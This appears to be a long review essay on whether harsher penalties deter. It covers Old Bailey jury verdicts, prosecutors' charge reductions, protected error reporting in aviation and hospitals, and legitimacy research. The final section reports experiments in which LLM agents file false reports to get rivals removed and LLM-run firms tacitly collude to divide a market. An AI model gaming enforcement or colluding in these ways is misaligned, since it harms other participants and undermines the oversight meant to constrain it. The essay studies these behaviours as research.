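Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, measured this effect using Old Bailey trials from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty one offence at a time: shoplifting in 1820, animal theft in 1832, housebreaking in 1833 and burglary in 1837. Judges then mostly sentenced offenders to transportation (exile to a penal colony) and later to prison.

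London had also recently acquired a police force and defence lawyers were becoming more active, so burglary verdicts might have changed after 1837 even without abolition. Bindler and Hjalmarsson used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose the conviction rate for burglary rose from 60% to 72% after abolition, while the rate for offences with unchanged penalties rose from 60% to 64%. The estimated effect of abolition would be 8 percentage points (12 − 4). The method assumes that without abolition, both rates would have changed by the same amount.

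The table shows their estimates, which use about 105,000 trials from 1803 to 1871.

| Outcome | Change after abolition, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Jury convicts on any charge | +7.6 |
| Jury convicts on the original charge | +15.9 |
| Convicted defendants found guilty only of a lesser offence | −15.3 |
| Convicted defendants whom the jury recommends for mercy | −6.0 |

The American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that convictions on any charge rose by 22 percentage points, nearly three times the 7.6 points that Bindler and Hjalmarsson estimate. Even the smaller figure is somewhat uncertain, because it is statistically significant in their main test (p = 0.047) but not in a stricter one that allows for the small number of offence categories (p = 0.113). The rise in convictions on the original charge is significant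 in both tests. The evidence that juries stopped reducing charges is therefore stronger than the evidence that they convicted more people overall.

Abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction for violent and sexual offences by 37%, probably because jurors who wanted to avoid a death sentence had often had no lesser offence to choose and so had to acquit. For property crimes, the chance of conviction on any charge hardly changed, but the chance of conviction on the original charge rose by 21%, because jurors no longer had a reason to undervalue the goods to reduce the charge.

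These changes do not necessarily mean that the death penalty deterred less than its replacement. Suppose the king had nine in ten condemned people transported instead of hanged, and people regarded hanging as five times as bad as transportation. A death sentence would then be 1.4 times as bad as transportation on average (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1). Replacing it with transportation would raise the expected sanction only if convictions rose by more than 40%. The 37% rise for violent and sexual offences comes close, but the rise for all offences was only about 11%.

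Bindler and Hjalmarsson checked several other explanations. Conviction rates for the two groups of offences had moved in parallel before the reforms, and leaving out any one offence did not change the results. They also tested whether abolition had led victims to bring stronger cases to court, by searching the trial reports for words such as "evidence," "police" and "witness" as a rough measure of each case's quality. These words did not become more common after abolition. If victims instead became willing to prosecute weaker cases, the true effect on juries was larger than the estimate.

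Bindler and Hjalmarsson also studied the American Revolution, when Britain suddenly lost the colonies to which it had been sending most of its convicts, typically for seven years. From 1776, judges turned to prison, a milder sentence, for crimes that did not carry death, and the conviction rate for those crimes rose by about 5 percentage points. When transportation resumed, to Australia, the rate fell again, but not by a statistically significant amount. Nearly every offence had carried transportation, so the researchers had no good comparison group and could not rule out other effects of the war.

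Heavy penalties also made the law less equal. When Parliament abolished the death penalty for a violent crime, the chance of conviction rose by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men, which suggests that juries had been protecting women in particular. *The Persistence of the Criminal Justice Gender Gap* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2020) attributes this protection to paternalism among the men who judged them. A penalty that jurors apply only to people they dislike may deter those people and few others.

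### From the Old Bailey to modern courts

Jurors at the Old Bailey had unusual freedom. In 1833 the average trial lasted eight and a half minutes, and for much of the period defendants had to prove their innocence. Hjalmarsson compares these trials to the sentencing stage of a modern trial. A modern jury that hears days of evidence may find it harder to ignore the facts.

The reforms also changed penalties far more than most modern reforms do. Jurors who would hesitate to hang a pickpocket may still convict as readily when a sentence rises from two years to three. Hjalmarsson considers it an open question how large a change has to be before juries respond. Most modern studies use mock juries, whose members decide simplified cases and know that nobody will go to prison.

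### Prosecutors who reduce the charge

The modern evidence about prosecutors is better. They can avoid a mandatory sentence by choosing a lesser charge. In California, for example, prosecutors could charge some offences as either felonies or misdemeanours. For someone with two strikes, that choice could decide whether they faced 25 years to life.

Bjerk (2005), in *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty*, found that after several states passed three-strikes laws in the 1990s, prosecutors became significantly more likely to reduce a felony arrest to a misdemeanour charge when a felony conviction would have triggered the law. According to Hjalmarsson in Probable Causation, they were almost twice as likely to do so. Bjerk also found that researchers who ignore these reductions can overstate the laws' effect on average sentences by almost 30%.

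Prosecutors therefore weakened the laws' effect on sentences, but probably did not reverse it. Suppose they usually reduce 10% of felony charges to misdemeanours, but reduce 20% when a conviction would count as a third strike. If the felony carries 5 years without the law and 22 with it, the average sentence still rises from 4.5 years to 17.6, ignoring any time served for misdemeanours. The larger problem may be unfairness, since two people who commit the same theft can receive sentences that differ by decades depending on who prosecutes them.

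Severity can also help prosecutors catch other offenders. The Department of Justice Canada's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties* describes an argument that heavy mandatory sentences encourage defendants to give evidence against their accomplices in return for an exemption. In this case severity increases the certainty of punishment, at least for crimes committed in groups. But the same pressure can lead innocent people to plead guilty. An innocent defendant with a 10% chance of being convicted and sentenced to 25 years would lose 2.5 years on average by going to trial, and may therefore accept a plea deal of two years.

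### Protected reports in aviation

Often the only person who could report a mistake is the one who made it. Suppose the authority discovers 5% of the occasions when a pilot strays from an assigned altitude without reporting it, and suspends the pilot's licence for 30 days. A pilot who stays silent loses 1.5 days on average, while one who reports the mistake loses 30, a difference of 28.5 days. Doubling the suspension raises that difference to 57 days.

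American aviation deals with this by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules, but its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report safety problems to NASA, which acts as a third party. The scheme began in 1976, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*.

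People who report get two kinds of protection. *FAR Decoded*, a guide from the flight-training company Angle of Attack, explains that the FAA may not use their reports against them when it seeks a fine or action against a licence. And if the FAA discovers the violation another way, a pilot can avoid the penalty by proving that he sent NASA a report within 10 days. In the example, the pilot therefore loses nothing by reporting, but loses 1.5 days on average by staying silent.

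According to Plane & Pilot, people in aviation file tens of thousands of reports a year under the scheme. Investigators can use these reports to find dangers such as confusing procedures. But it is unclear how many of the reports are due to the immunity, because there is no similar group without it for comparison.

### Blame and error reports in hospitals

Hospitals face the same problem, because a nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose may be the only person who notices. In 1996 the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She had expected better-run teams to make fewer errors, but the units whose staff rated their manager and teamwork more highly had more recorded errors. She attributed this to staff there feeling safer discussing their mistakes.

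This result can occur even if the better-run teams make fewer errors. Suppose one ward makes 100 errors and reports 10, while another makes 60 and reports 30. The second ward is safer but has three times as many errors on record. A hospital that punished wards for high recorded error counts would punish the safer ward and give staff a reason to report less.

Edmondson's evidence is correlational, as is most of the hospital research on blame and reporting. Researchers typically ask staff how punitive their workplace feels and compare the answers with the number of errors staff report or say they would report. Well-staffed wards may have a friendlier atmosphere and more time to fill in forms, and wards with sicker patients give more drugs and so have more chances to make mistakes. These studies also rarely vary the size of a penalty. Researchers could run a stronger test by randomly assigning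 some wards to a system without penalties for honest mistakes and having outsiders count the errors in every ward. They could then see whether staff report a larger share of their errors and whether they make more of them.

### Lower penalties for people who report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out the theory behind the discount for confession that Polinsky and Shavell describe. If an authority inspects people with probability p and fines violators an amount s, it can lower the fine to ps for anyone who confesses, and deterrence will be no weaker. Violators are then no worse off if they confess, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that they will confess.

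The authority saves money because it no longer has to inspect people who have confessed. Imagine 1,000 factories, of which 200 leak a chemical. The authority inspects 10% of factories at random, at a cost of 500 each, and fines violators 10,000. Without self-reporting, its 100 inspections cost 50,000. If it cuts the fine to 1,000 for factories that confess, the 200 violators confess and it inspects only 10% of the other 800, which costs 40,000. Violators then face a certain fine of 1,000 instead of a 10% chance of a 10,000 fine.

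The method also works when violations differ in seriousness, but the authority then has to check some confessions, because a factory with a large leak might confess to a small one. If the fine for confessing is 1,000 for a large leak and 400 for a small one, the authority should inspect 6.25% of the factories that report a small leak, and raise the total fine to 10,000 for any that lied. A lie then costs 1,000 on average (400 + 0.0625 × 9,600), the same as an honest confession. The highest inspection rate should apply to factories that report nothing, and the authority does not need to inspect those that admit to a large leak.

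Kaplow and Shavell recommend leniency only for people who report their own violations. In their basic model, the best fine for people who hide a violation is still the maximum, as in Becker's argument. The threat of the maximum fine leads all the guilty to confess and pay the lower one, so the authority never has to impose the maximum on a guilty person.

But inspectors make mistakes, and then the heavy fine falls only on the innocent. If inspectors wrongly find a leak in 2% of clean factories, the 80 inspections lead to one or two fines of 10,000 a year. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that such errors may be a reason to reduce the heavier penalty when people dislike risk or when the sanction is prison. They still favour self-reporting, because without it the authority would need to impose harsh sanctions on the guilty as well.

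### Immunity and carelessness

Aviation's scheme is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's. Under theirs, violators who confess pay the expected sanction, whereas a pilot who qualifies for immunity receives no penalty, which could make pilots less careful. Suppose double-checking an altitude takes 3 units of effort per flight and prevents a 1% chance of a violation. If the FAA would detect 40% of violations and the penalty is equivalent to losing 1,000 units, checking saves the pilot an expected 4 units and is worthwhile, but with immunity it saves nothing.

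Pilots have a strong reason to be careful even without penalties, because they may die in a crash. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug does not run the same risk, so it is less safe to assume that hospitals can remove penalties without staff becoming less careful. But penalties prevent fewer errors when people do not realise they are making one.

The aviation scheme limits the danger by denying immunity for the behaviour that penalties can most easily deter. Intentional violations, crimes and accidents do not qualify. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, CFI Notebook's guide for flight instructors, immunity also does not cover incidents that reveal a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years. A repeat offender can therefore face the full penalty, much as under Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

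These exclusions leave some incentive to hide violations. A pilot who deliberately took a shortcut gains no immunity by reporting it, and one who made an honest mistake may worry that the FAA will call it deliberate. As the exclusions get wider and vaguer, more people who made honest mistakes will decide that silence is safer. But if the exclusions are too narrow, people can take risks on purpose and gain immunity by reporting them afterwards.

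## Surveys and experiments on legitimacy

Jurors who think a penalty is excessive can refuse to convict, and witnesses can stay silent. Some researchers argue more broadly that when an authority punishes people more than they seem to deserve, the public loses respect for it and becomes less willing to obey its other rules. An excessive penalty for littering could then lead to more tax evasion, which a study of littering alone would not measure.

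### Fair procedures and deserved punishments

Tom Tyler's theory is that legitimacy leads people to obey, and that it comes mainly from fair procedures. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) lists what people want from the police: a chance to have their say, neutral decisions, respectful treatment and sincere motives. Psychologists call this procedural justice. On this theory, a driver who loses in court may still accept the verdict if the judge listened and was impartial.

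The legal scholar Paul Robinson argues that criminal law earns obedience by giving offenders the punishments ordinary people think they deserve. He calls this standard empirical desert, because researchers can measure a community's views, and says that a legal system with a reputation for meeting it has moral credibility. Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, describe several ways moral credibility could reduce crime. A conviction brings shame only if neighbours trust that convicted people did something wrong. Witnesses and jurors cooperate more readily with a system they consider just. People are also more likely to obey a rule whose purpose they do not understand if the law has usually matched their sense of right and wrong.

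The two theories make different predictions when a fair procedure leads to a disproportionate penalty. Suppose a driver loses his licence for life for going 11 km/h over the limit, after an impartial judge has listened politely to his explanation. Tyler's theory predicts little loss of respect for the law, while Robinson's predicts a large loss. If a contemptuous officer gives the driver a modest fine instead, the predictions reverse. Bowers and Robinson think that such conflicts are uncommon and that an authority should put just results ahead of fair procedure when it cannot have both.

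Ordinary people's sense of what offenders deserve also conflicts with Becker's argument for rare, heavy penalties. In *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility*, Robinson and Holcomb (2022) describe experiments in which people read about crimes and recommended harsher sentences for more blameworthy offenders, but took little account of how hard the crime was to detect. Under Becker's argument, a minor offence that is rarely detected should carry a heavy penalty, which most people would probably consider undeserved.

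People also seem reluctant to punish someone merely for being dangerous. In another of these experiments, 86% of participants recommended prison for a man who had killed out of jealousy at work. Only 7% recommended it if an inoperable brain tumour had made him violent, although he remained dangerous. Most of the others preferred sending him to a mental hospital to releasing him. A long sentence for a petty third strike may therefore seem unjust even if the thief is likely to steal again.

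However, Bowers and Robinson accept that a community's shared intuitions can be wrong. Empirical desert is a theory about what makes people obey, so a penalty could satisfy it and still be unjust.

### What the surveys show

In his best-known survey, Tyler questioned people in Chicago twice, a year apart, about their views of the law and how often they broke everyday rules. Robinson and Holcomb report that the relative weights he found for influences on compliance were 0.33 for morality, 0.11 for legitimacy and 0.02 for deterrence.

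Robinson and Holcomb take these figures as evidence that just results matter nearly three times as much as fair procedures. But morality in Tyler's survey means how wrong a person thinks it is to break a particular law. Someone can think littering is very wrong and still find a $5,000 fine for it absurd. The 0.33 therefore shows that people's own moral views matter, but not that their compliance depends on whether the law's punishments are just.

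*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies, some of which measured past offending and others people's intentions. The table shows the average correlations. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

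| Relationship | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedures and legitimacy | 0.47 | 22% |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 2% |
| Fair procedures and compliance | 0.10 | 1% |

People who think the police and courts act fairly usually also think them legitimate. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) covers 123 studies of this relationship, with 200,966 participants. But neither belief strongly predicts whether someone obeys the law. Even if the correlations in the table were entirely causal, raising perceived fairness by one standard deviation would raise compliance by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A little over half of that increase would come from people seeing the police and courts as more legitimate.

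Attitude surveys show a similar pattern. In European data that Robinson and Holcomb cite, people were 3.5 percentage points more likely to consider cheating on taxes unjustified for each one-step rise in their trust in the legal system. The study did not measure whether they cheated.

These surveys covered trust and fair treatment but did not compare mild penalties with severe ones. They help show what an authority might lose if its legitimacy fell, but not whether a severe penalty would reduce that legitimacy.

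### Whether fair treatment causes compliance

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated. But they see no good evidence that a policy of treating people more fairly increases legitimacy, or that greater legitimacy makes people obey the law. They point to the shortage of randomised trials, but also argue that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so a few respectful encounters may do little to change it.

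A shared cause could produce the correlations. Suppose half of a town's young people grow up in families that distrust the police and tolerate petty theft. These young people may be more likely than the others to describe a traffic stop as unfair, to deny that the police are legitimate and to steal. All three would be correlated even if officers treated everyone the same way.

Belief in an authority's legitimacy may also affect how fair people perceive it to be. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study by Walters of young men with long histories of delinquency. The men's belief in the law's legitimacy at age 18 predicted how fair they considered its procedures at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict legitimacy at 19. People who already reject an authority may notice its faults more. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, which also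 examined the order of events, concludes that it is unclear whether fair policing builds legitimacy among young offenders.

When Walters and Bolger used only studies that followed people over time, legitimacy still predicted compliance, but fair procedures no longer had a reliable direct link with compliance. This supports the part of Tyler's theory that connects legitimacy to behaviour. But people's upbringing could still explain both legitimacy and compliance, since measuring legitimacy first does not rule out an earlier cause.

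Trials in which the police changed their behaviour are better evidence of causation. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (Mazerolle and colleagues, 2013) reviewed programmes in which officers let people speak, stayed neutral or showed respect. These programmes improved satisfaction with the police and a combined measure of cooperation and compliance. Their effect on legitimacy was positive but not statistically significant. The trials therefore support treating people fairly, but give less support to Tyler's explanation of why it works.

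*The Limits of Procedural Justice* also finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer substantially improve public cooperation, or that fair procedures increase cooperation more than fair outcomes do. The current evidence is too weak to rely on Tyler's claim that procedure matters more than outcome. If that claim were well supported, it would be a reason to worry less about severe penalties, as long as officials imposed them politely and impartially.

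Nagin and Telep are most sceptical that legitimacy matters for predatory crimes such as robbery, since people condemn these crimes whatever they think of the police. Their reasoning leaves more room for legitimacy to matter for minor rules. For example, someone may put the rubbish out on the right day mainly because they respect the city council.

### Experiments on perceived injustice

Experiments can separate the effect of injustice from that of upbringing by controlling what people read about the law. In *Flouting the Law*, Nadler (2005) tested whether one unjust law makes people more willing to break unrelated ones. Participants read newspaper stories that presented laws as just or unjust. One of the unjust laws let the government seize the property of an innocent farmer whose land a marijuana grower had used.

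Participants then said, in what they believed was a separate study, how likely they were to break other laws, including traffic and copyright rules. Those who had read about unjust laws said they were more likely to break these other laws. Because the two studies seemed unrelated, participants had less reason to give the answers they thought Nadler wanted.

The farmer had done nothing wrong, so seizing his property is closer to a false positive than to a heavy penalty for a minor violation. In two further experiments with mock jurors, the injustice was that a wrongdoer went unpunished. *The Effects of Perceived Injustice on Deference to the Law*, an earlier version of the work, reports that the effect on jurors also depended on their racial or gender group when the case drew attention to that group. Nadler's results support the idea that injustice in one part of the law can damage respect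 for the rest, but they do not isolate the effect of penalty severity.

Robinson, Geoffrey Goodwin and Michael Reisig studied the same question in 2010. Participants first said whether they would report a crime or help the police investigate one, and whether they saw a conviction as a reliable sign of wrongdoing. They then read accounts of the justice system punishing people unjustly or failing to do justice. When they answered again, they were less willing to help and less inclined to trust the law's judgements.

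People who answer the same questions before and after reading shocking stories can easily guess what the researchers expect. A second study reduced this problem by giving three separate groups different amounts of disillusioning material. The groups that became more disillusioned also became less willing to comply. A third study found a similar relationship in large existing surveys.

The accounts included failures of justice as well as unjust punishments, so we cannot attribute the decline to excessive severity alone. An authority could also lose moral credibility by making a penalty too light. For example, if most people think drink-driving deserves a licence suspension, replacing the suspension with a small fine might reduce their respect for the law.

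Both Nadler's first experiment and the 2010 studies measured what people said they would do. The criminologists Julian Roberts and Jan de Keijser object that this does not show how people behave. Someone who has just read about an innocent farmer losing his land may feel rebellious for a short time but still obey the speed limit on the way home. Robinson and Holcomb reply that few governments would let researchers make their justice systems less fair to see whether crime increased.

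*Moral Spillovers* reports two smaller experiments that did measure behaviour. In one, participants who saw an outcome that violated their moral standards were angrier and more likely to take a pen they had borrowed. In the other, people who recalled someone else's moral violation were more likely to cheat on a task than people in a neutral condition or people made angry in another way, so anger alone does not seem to explain the cheating. These results partly answer the objection about stated intentions, but they concern moral violations in general, not heavy penalties for minor offences, and taking a pen in a laboratory is very different from evading taxes a year later.

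### How far a penalty must depart from desert

The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin expects people to become less law-abiding only after "significant, continuous and highly publicized departures from lay views" about punishment. In 2013 he and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein reported a study suggesting that punishments out of line with community views had no significant or lasting effect on willingness to obey the law. Robinson and two colleagues criticised the study's methods and argued that its results supported empirical desert.

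John Rappaport, another critic, points out that Robinson's participants read about extreme cases, such as a 50-year sentence for a teenager who had made a reasonable mistake about a sexual partner's age. Even these cases reduced participants' stated willingness to comply only slightly. Rappaport infers that mild injustices would have little or no effect on compliance.

Robinson and Holcomb reply that even a small change is notable, because participants arrived with settled views of the justice system that a short experiment could change only slightly. They also say that disproportionate sentences are common in real life, such as those under three-strikes laws and criminal penalties for regulatory violations. Finally, they argue that each small loss of moral credibility brings a small loss of compliance, with no threshold.

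A relationship without a threshold can still be nearly flat for small injustices. Suppose people rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far a penalty exceeds what the offender deserves. The table compares two possible relationships that both rise steadily.

| Excess over what is deserved | Loss of compliance if it is excess ÷ 10 | Loss of compliance if it is excess² ÷ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 points | 0.025 points |
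| 20 | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 80 | 8 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 10 points |

Experiments with outrageous cases show roughly what happens near the bottom of the table, but they cannot show which column is right for a parking fine that most people consider somewhat too high. Robinson and Holcomb's reply on this point is weaker than their answer about the size of the effects, because three groups of disillusioned participants are too few to show the shape of the curve.

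People must also know about a penalty before it can change their view of the law. Everyone in an experiment reads the case, but many people outside experiments do not know the penalties, as the survey of Queensland drivers showed. An excessive penalty for a minor offence may change the views of the few people who receive it and their families long before it changes the views of the public.

### Crackdowns on minor offences

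Robinson and Holcomb also rely on historical cases, several of which involved harsh treatment of minor offences. In Berlin after the Second World War, the Soviet authorities imposed increasingly severe penalties for unauthorised trading, but the stigma of breaking the law declined and violations increased. During the 1918 influenza epidemic, the authorities in Tucson, Arizona, arrested and jailed people for not wearing masks, but many residents still refused.

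A third case comes from Tepito, a poor district of Mexico City. In 2003 a security campaign brought stiff fines for petty offences, along with cameras and many more police. Residents drove off 1,200 officers, and crime in the district later rose.

Each of these cases has other plausible explanations. Berliners were short of food and coal, which gave them a strong reason to trade illegally whatever the penalty. People in Tucson objected to wearing masks, so a small fine might have met the same resistance. In Tepito, many residents resented a campaign that an unelected foreign consultant had designed and that seemed to target poor street traders. More police may also have recorded more of the crime already taking place.

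The cases are also hard to generalise from because Robinson and Holcomb chose examples in which respect for the law and compliance fell together. A fair test would include places where penalties became harsher and compliance improved, and places where crime fell without any gain in respect. The United States may be an example of the second kind, since Tyler and colleagues note that its dramatic fall in crime did not increase police legitimacy. Many things affect crime, so this example does not refute either theory, and a historical case in which crime rose is equally inconclusive.

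### Harsh discipline and adolescents

Parents punish minor violations far more often than courts do, so families are a useful place to study severity. In an article for the social science website The Society Pages, the sociologist Herbert Rodrigues describes a study that followed 800 students in São Paulo from age 11 to 14. The students reported how their parents disciplined them, whether they thought their parents had a right to make rules, and how often they broke rules.

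Students whose parents often yelled, threatened them or used physical punishment were less likely to see their parents as legitimate authorities, and students who did not see them as legitimate broke more rules. Students whose parents set clear rules were more likely to see them as legitimate, as were those whose parents practiced procedural justice, such as letting children explain themselves before deciding on a punishment.

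Rodrigues reports that legitimacy fully mediated the relationship between discipline and rule-breaking, meaning that discipline had no direct association with rule-breaking once the analysis accounted for legitimacy. This fits the theory that harsh discipline leads to rule-breaking by damaging legitimacy, but the effect could also run the other way. A child who keeps breaking rules may provoke more yelling and come to resent the parents who yell. Following the students over several years makes it easier to see which change came first, but cannot rule out other causes, such as a stressful home.

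The study also mixes severity with unfair treatment. A parent who shouts and hits is both harsher and less respectful than one who calmly explains a punishment. To isolate severity, a researcher would have to compare parents who are equally calm but punish differently, such as by taking away a phone for a day or for a month. Rodrigues's result may therefore support Tyler's theory of fair procedure more than the claim that long or heavy punishments backfire.

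*Learning About the Binding Nature of the Law* uses data on 800 adolescents of the same ages in São Paulo. Exposure to police violence was associated with weaker belief in the law's legitimacy and with more self-reported offending. The study has a similar limitation, because an assault by an officer is an abuse of power, whereas a heavy fine may be lawful and follow a fair hearing.

### Severity for minor acts

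The evidence is strong enough to treat a loss of legitimacy as a serious risk when penalties are grossly excessive and widely known, or when officials impose them with contempt. It does not show that a moderately heavy penalty for a minor violation reduces legitimacy if the procedure is fair. None of the surveys or experiments here varied the penalty for the same minor offence, kept the procedure the same and then measured whether people broke other rules. The exam and plagiarism experiments came closer, and in them harsher penalties helped when students trusted the institution or when the rules applied to everyone.

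A better test could use a university's real rules on overdue library books. Researchers could randomly assign departments to a small or large fine, and to a brief hearing or an automatic charge. Some months later, they could count cases of unpaid printing fees or unauthorised parking, which the library fines do not cover. If larger fines increased these violations even after a fair hearing, the result would support Robinson's theory. If the increase appeared only with automatic charges, it would support Tyler's theory.

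The test would need many participants, because a small loss of general compliance can outweigh a large drop in one offence. Suppose a heavy fine reduces littering from 100,000 cases a year to 80,000, while other minor violations number 2 million. If resentment of the fine increases those other violations by 2%, it adds 40,000, twice the number of littering cases the fine prevents.

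## Experiments with sanctions in societies of AI agents

A researcher who studies AI agents can set every penalty, record every violation and run the same small society dozens of times. Several groups have done this since 2025 with agents that run on large language models. The models receive no further training during these experiments, so a sanction can affect an agent's later choices only through the text the agent receives, such as a notice that it has paid a fine.

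### Deterring an agent and removing it

Sanctions can reduce violations by changing what agents do or by removing offenders from the system. Removal, a form of incapacitation, works even on agents that ignore threats. Suppose ten agents on a platform each break a rule 20 times a day. If the platform bans five of them, violations fall from 200 a day to 100, even though the other five behave as before. If it fines all ten and each then breaks the rule half as often, violations also fall to 100.

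The total number of violations therefore doesn't show whether a sanction deterred anyone. A researcher has to check whether the same agent behaves better after a sanction, or whether agents that have never been sanctioned behave better under the threat of a sanction.

A heavier fine may deter more, but a platform that already bans offenders permanently has no heavier sanction left. It can become stricter only by banning for smaller offences or on weaker evidence, and weaker evidence means more false positives.

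### Removal after a single report

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three environments in which agents could report each other for breaking written rules. In the first, agents wrote social media posts to promote products and competed for the votes of simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake whose stock could collapse.

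Half of the agents in each environment were meant to follow the rules, and the other half were bad actors. Some bad actors ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Others ran on an ordinary model with instructions to win at all costs, and some of these instructions also hinted at misusing reports or openly called for it.

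Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target for the rest of the run. When the specially trained bad actors were present, this rule removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators in the social media and chatbot environments. The bad actors filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a rival.

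In the fishing environment, the same bad actors reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also strategic, because overfishing leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. But when the bad actors had instructions to win at all costs, they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

These failures came from weak evidence as well as from severity. If every reported agent had been fined instead of removed, compliant agents would still have been punished, but they could have carried on. In another version, a small language model checked each report and removed the target only if it found a clear violation. This improved the results in all 12 combinations of environment and bad actor, though in one case the gain was too small to show in the rounded scores. But false reporters still lost nothing and could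 try again in the next round.

### Harsh and graduated penalties for false reports

Ye and Steinhardt then tested two ways of penalising false reporters. One removed a reporter as soon as the checking model rejected a single report. The other never removed anyone for a false report, but gave the reporter's later reports less weight. It calculated that weight as a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

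Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checking model has confirmed and f is the number it has rejected. The constant k sets how much more a false report counts than a true one. A new agent has no record, so its reliability is 2/3. The table uses k = 3, which Ye and Steinhardt use as an illustration.

| Agent's record | Calculation | Reliability | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3 |
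|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed report | 3/4 | 0.75 | – |
| One rejected report | 2/(3 + 3) | 0.33 | 6 |
| Two rejected reports | 2/(3 + 3 + 6) | 0.17 | 18 |
| Three rejected reports | 2/(3 + 3 + 6 + 9) | 0.10 | 36 |

Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a running total for the target, and the checking model examines the target once the total reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. Unless others also report the target, an agent with one rejected report must report it twice to trigger a check, and an agent with two rejected reports must report it four times.

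The penalty rises with each false report, much like the graduated sanctions that Ostrom described. With a fixed penalty and k = 3, an agent that filed equal numbers of true and false reports would settle at a reliability of 0.25, however many false reports it filed. With the rising penalty, its reliability keeps falling.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how much faster it removed violators than compliant agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than chance. A rule that steadily removed 30% of violators for every 10% of compliant agents would score 3. The table shows the results in the chatbot environment, where every version used the checking model.

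| Bad actors | No penalty for false reports | Removal after one rejected report | Falling reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unrelated bad data | 1.89 | 0.72 | 2.39 |
| Told to win at all costs | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.93 |
| Given a hint to misuse reports | 2.15 | 5.80 | 4.16 |
| Told openly to misuse reports | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.83 |

Removing false reporters immediately gave the best score in five of the 12 combinations, all with bad actors whose instructions encouraged false reports. It also gave the worst score in the experiment, 0.72, which means it removed compliant agents faster than violators. The reliability score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its lowest result was 1.77.

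The harsh rule did badly in some settings because compliant agents sometimes filed mistaken reports, and the checking model sometimes rejected correct ones. Suppose there are 50 compliant agents and 50 bad actors, and 10% of the compliant agents have a report rejected. If 60% of the bad actors have a report rejected, the harsh rule removes 30 bad actors and 5 compliant agents. If only 10% of the bad actors have one rejected, it removes 5 of each.

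This is the closest Ye and Steinhardt come to comparing severities, and it supports mild first penalties when an authority doesn't know how many offences are deliberate. The comparison is confounded because the reliability score also changes which reports the checking model examines. The sanction for breaking the rules of the environment itself was always removal.

The scores also measure only how well each rule chose which agents to remove, not whether the threat of removal improved any agent's behavior. Each round, agents saw a list of those removed, but they got no direct feedback on whether the checking model had accepted their reports. An agent with a falling reliability score therefore had little chance to learn that false reports were reducing its influence. The reliability score protected the other agents mainly by giving that agent's reports less weight.

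### Fines for firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that sanctions can change what agents do. In its simulated markets, two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude without communicating, by each taking over the market for one product. The experiment used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in six pairings.

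Some firms faced no rules. Others received a written prohibition on collusion, which named market division as an example and mentioned possible monitoring. A third group faced escalating sanctions. A program looked for signs of collusion and first issued a warning with no fine. It then fined firms 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm from the market for a few rounds. Firms that stopped dividing the market could return to good standing.

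Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion) by comparing it with the outcome expected from competing firms. The table shows the results of 90 runs under each set of rules.

| Rules | Average rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Ladder of sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

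The ladder reduced the average rating in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average rating was higher with the prohibition (3.60) than without it (2.93).

Suspending firms cannot explain the improvement, because the program issued only 12 suspensions, compared with 303 warnings and 427 fines. The firms must have changed how much of each product they made. The announced threat was seldom enough to prevent violations, since the program sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

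But the experiment does not show how much of the change was due to the fines. Each round, the firms also received a notice with their current status, advice to make both products, and the number of clean rounds they still needed for relief. The written prohibition came with no such feedback. Isolating the effect of the fines would have required a group that received the same notices but paid no fines.

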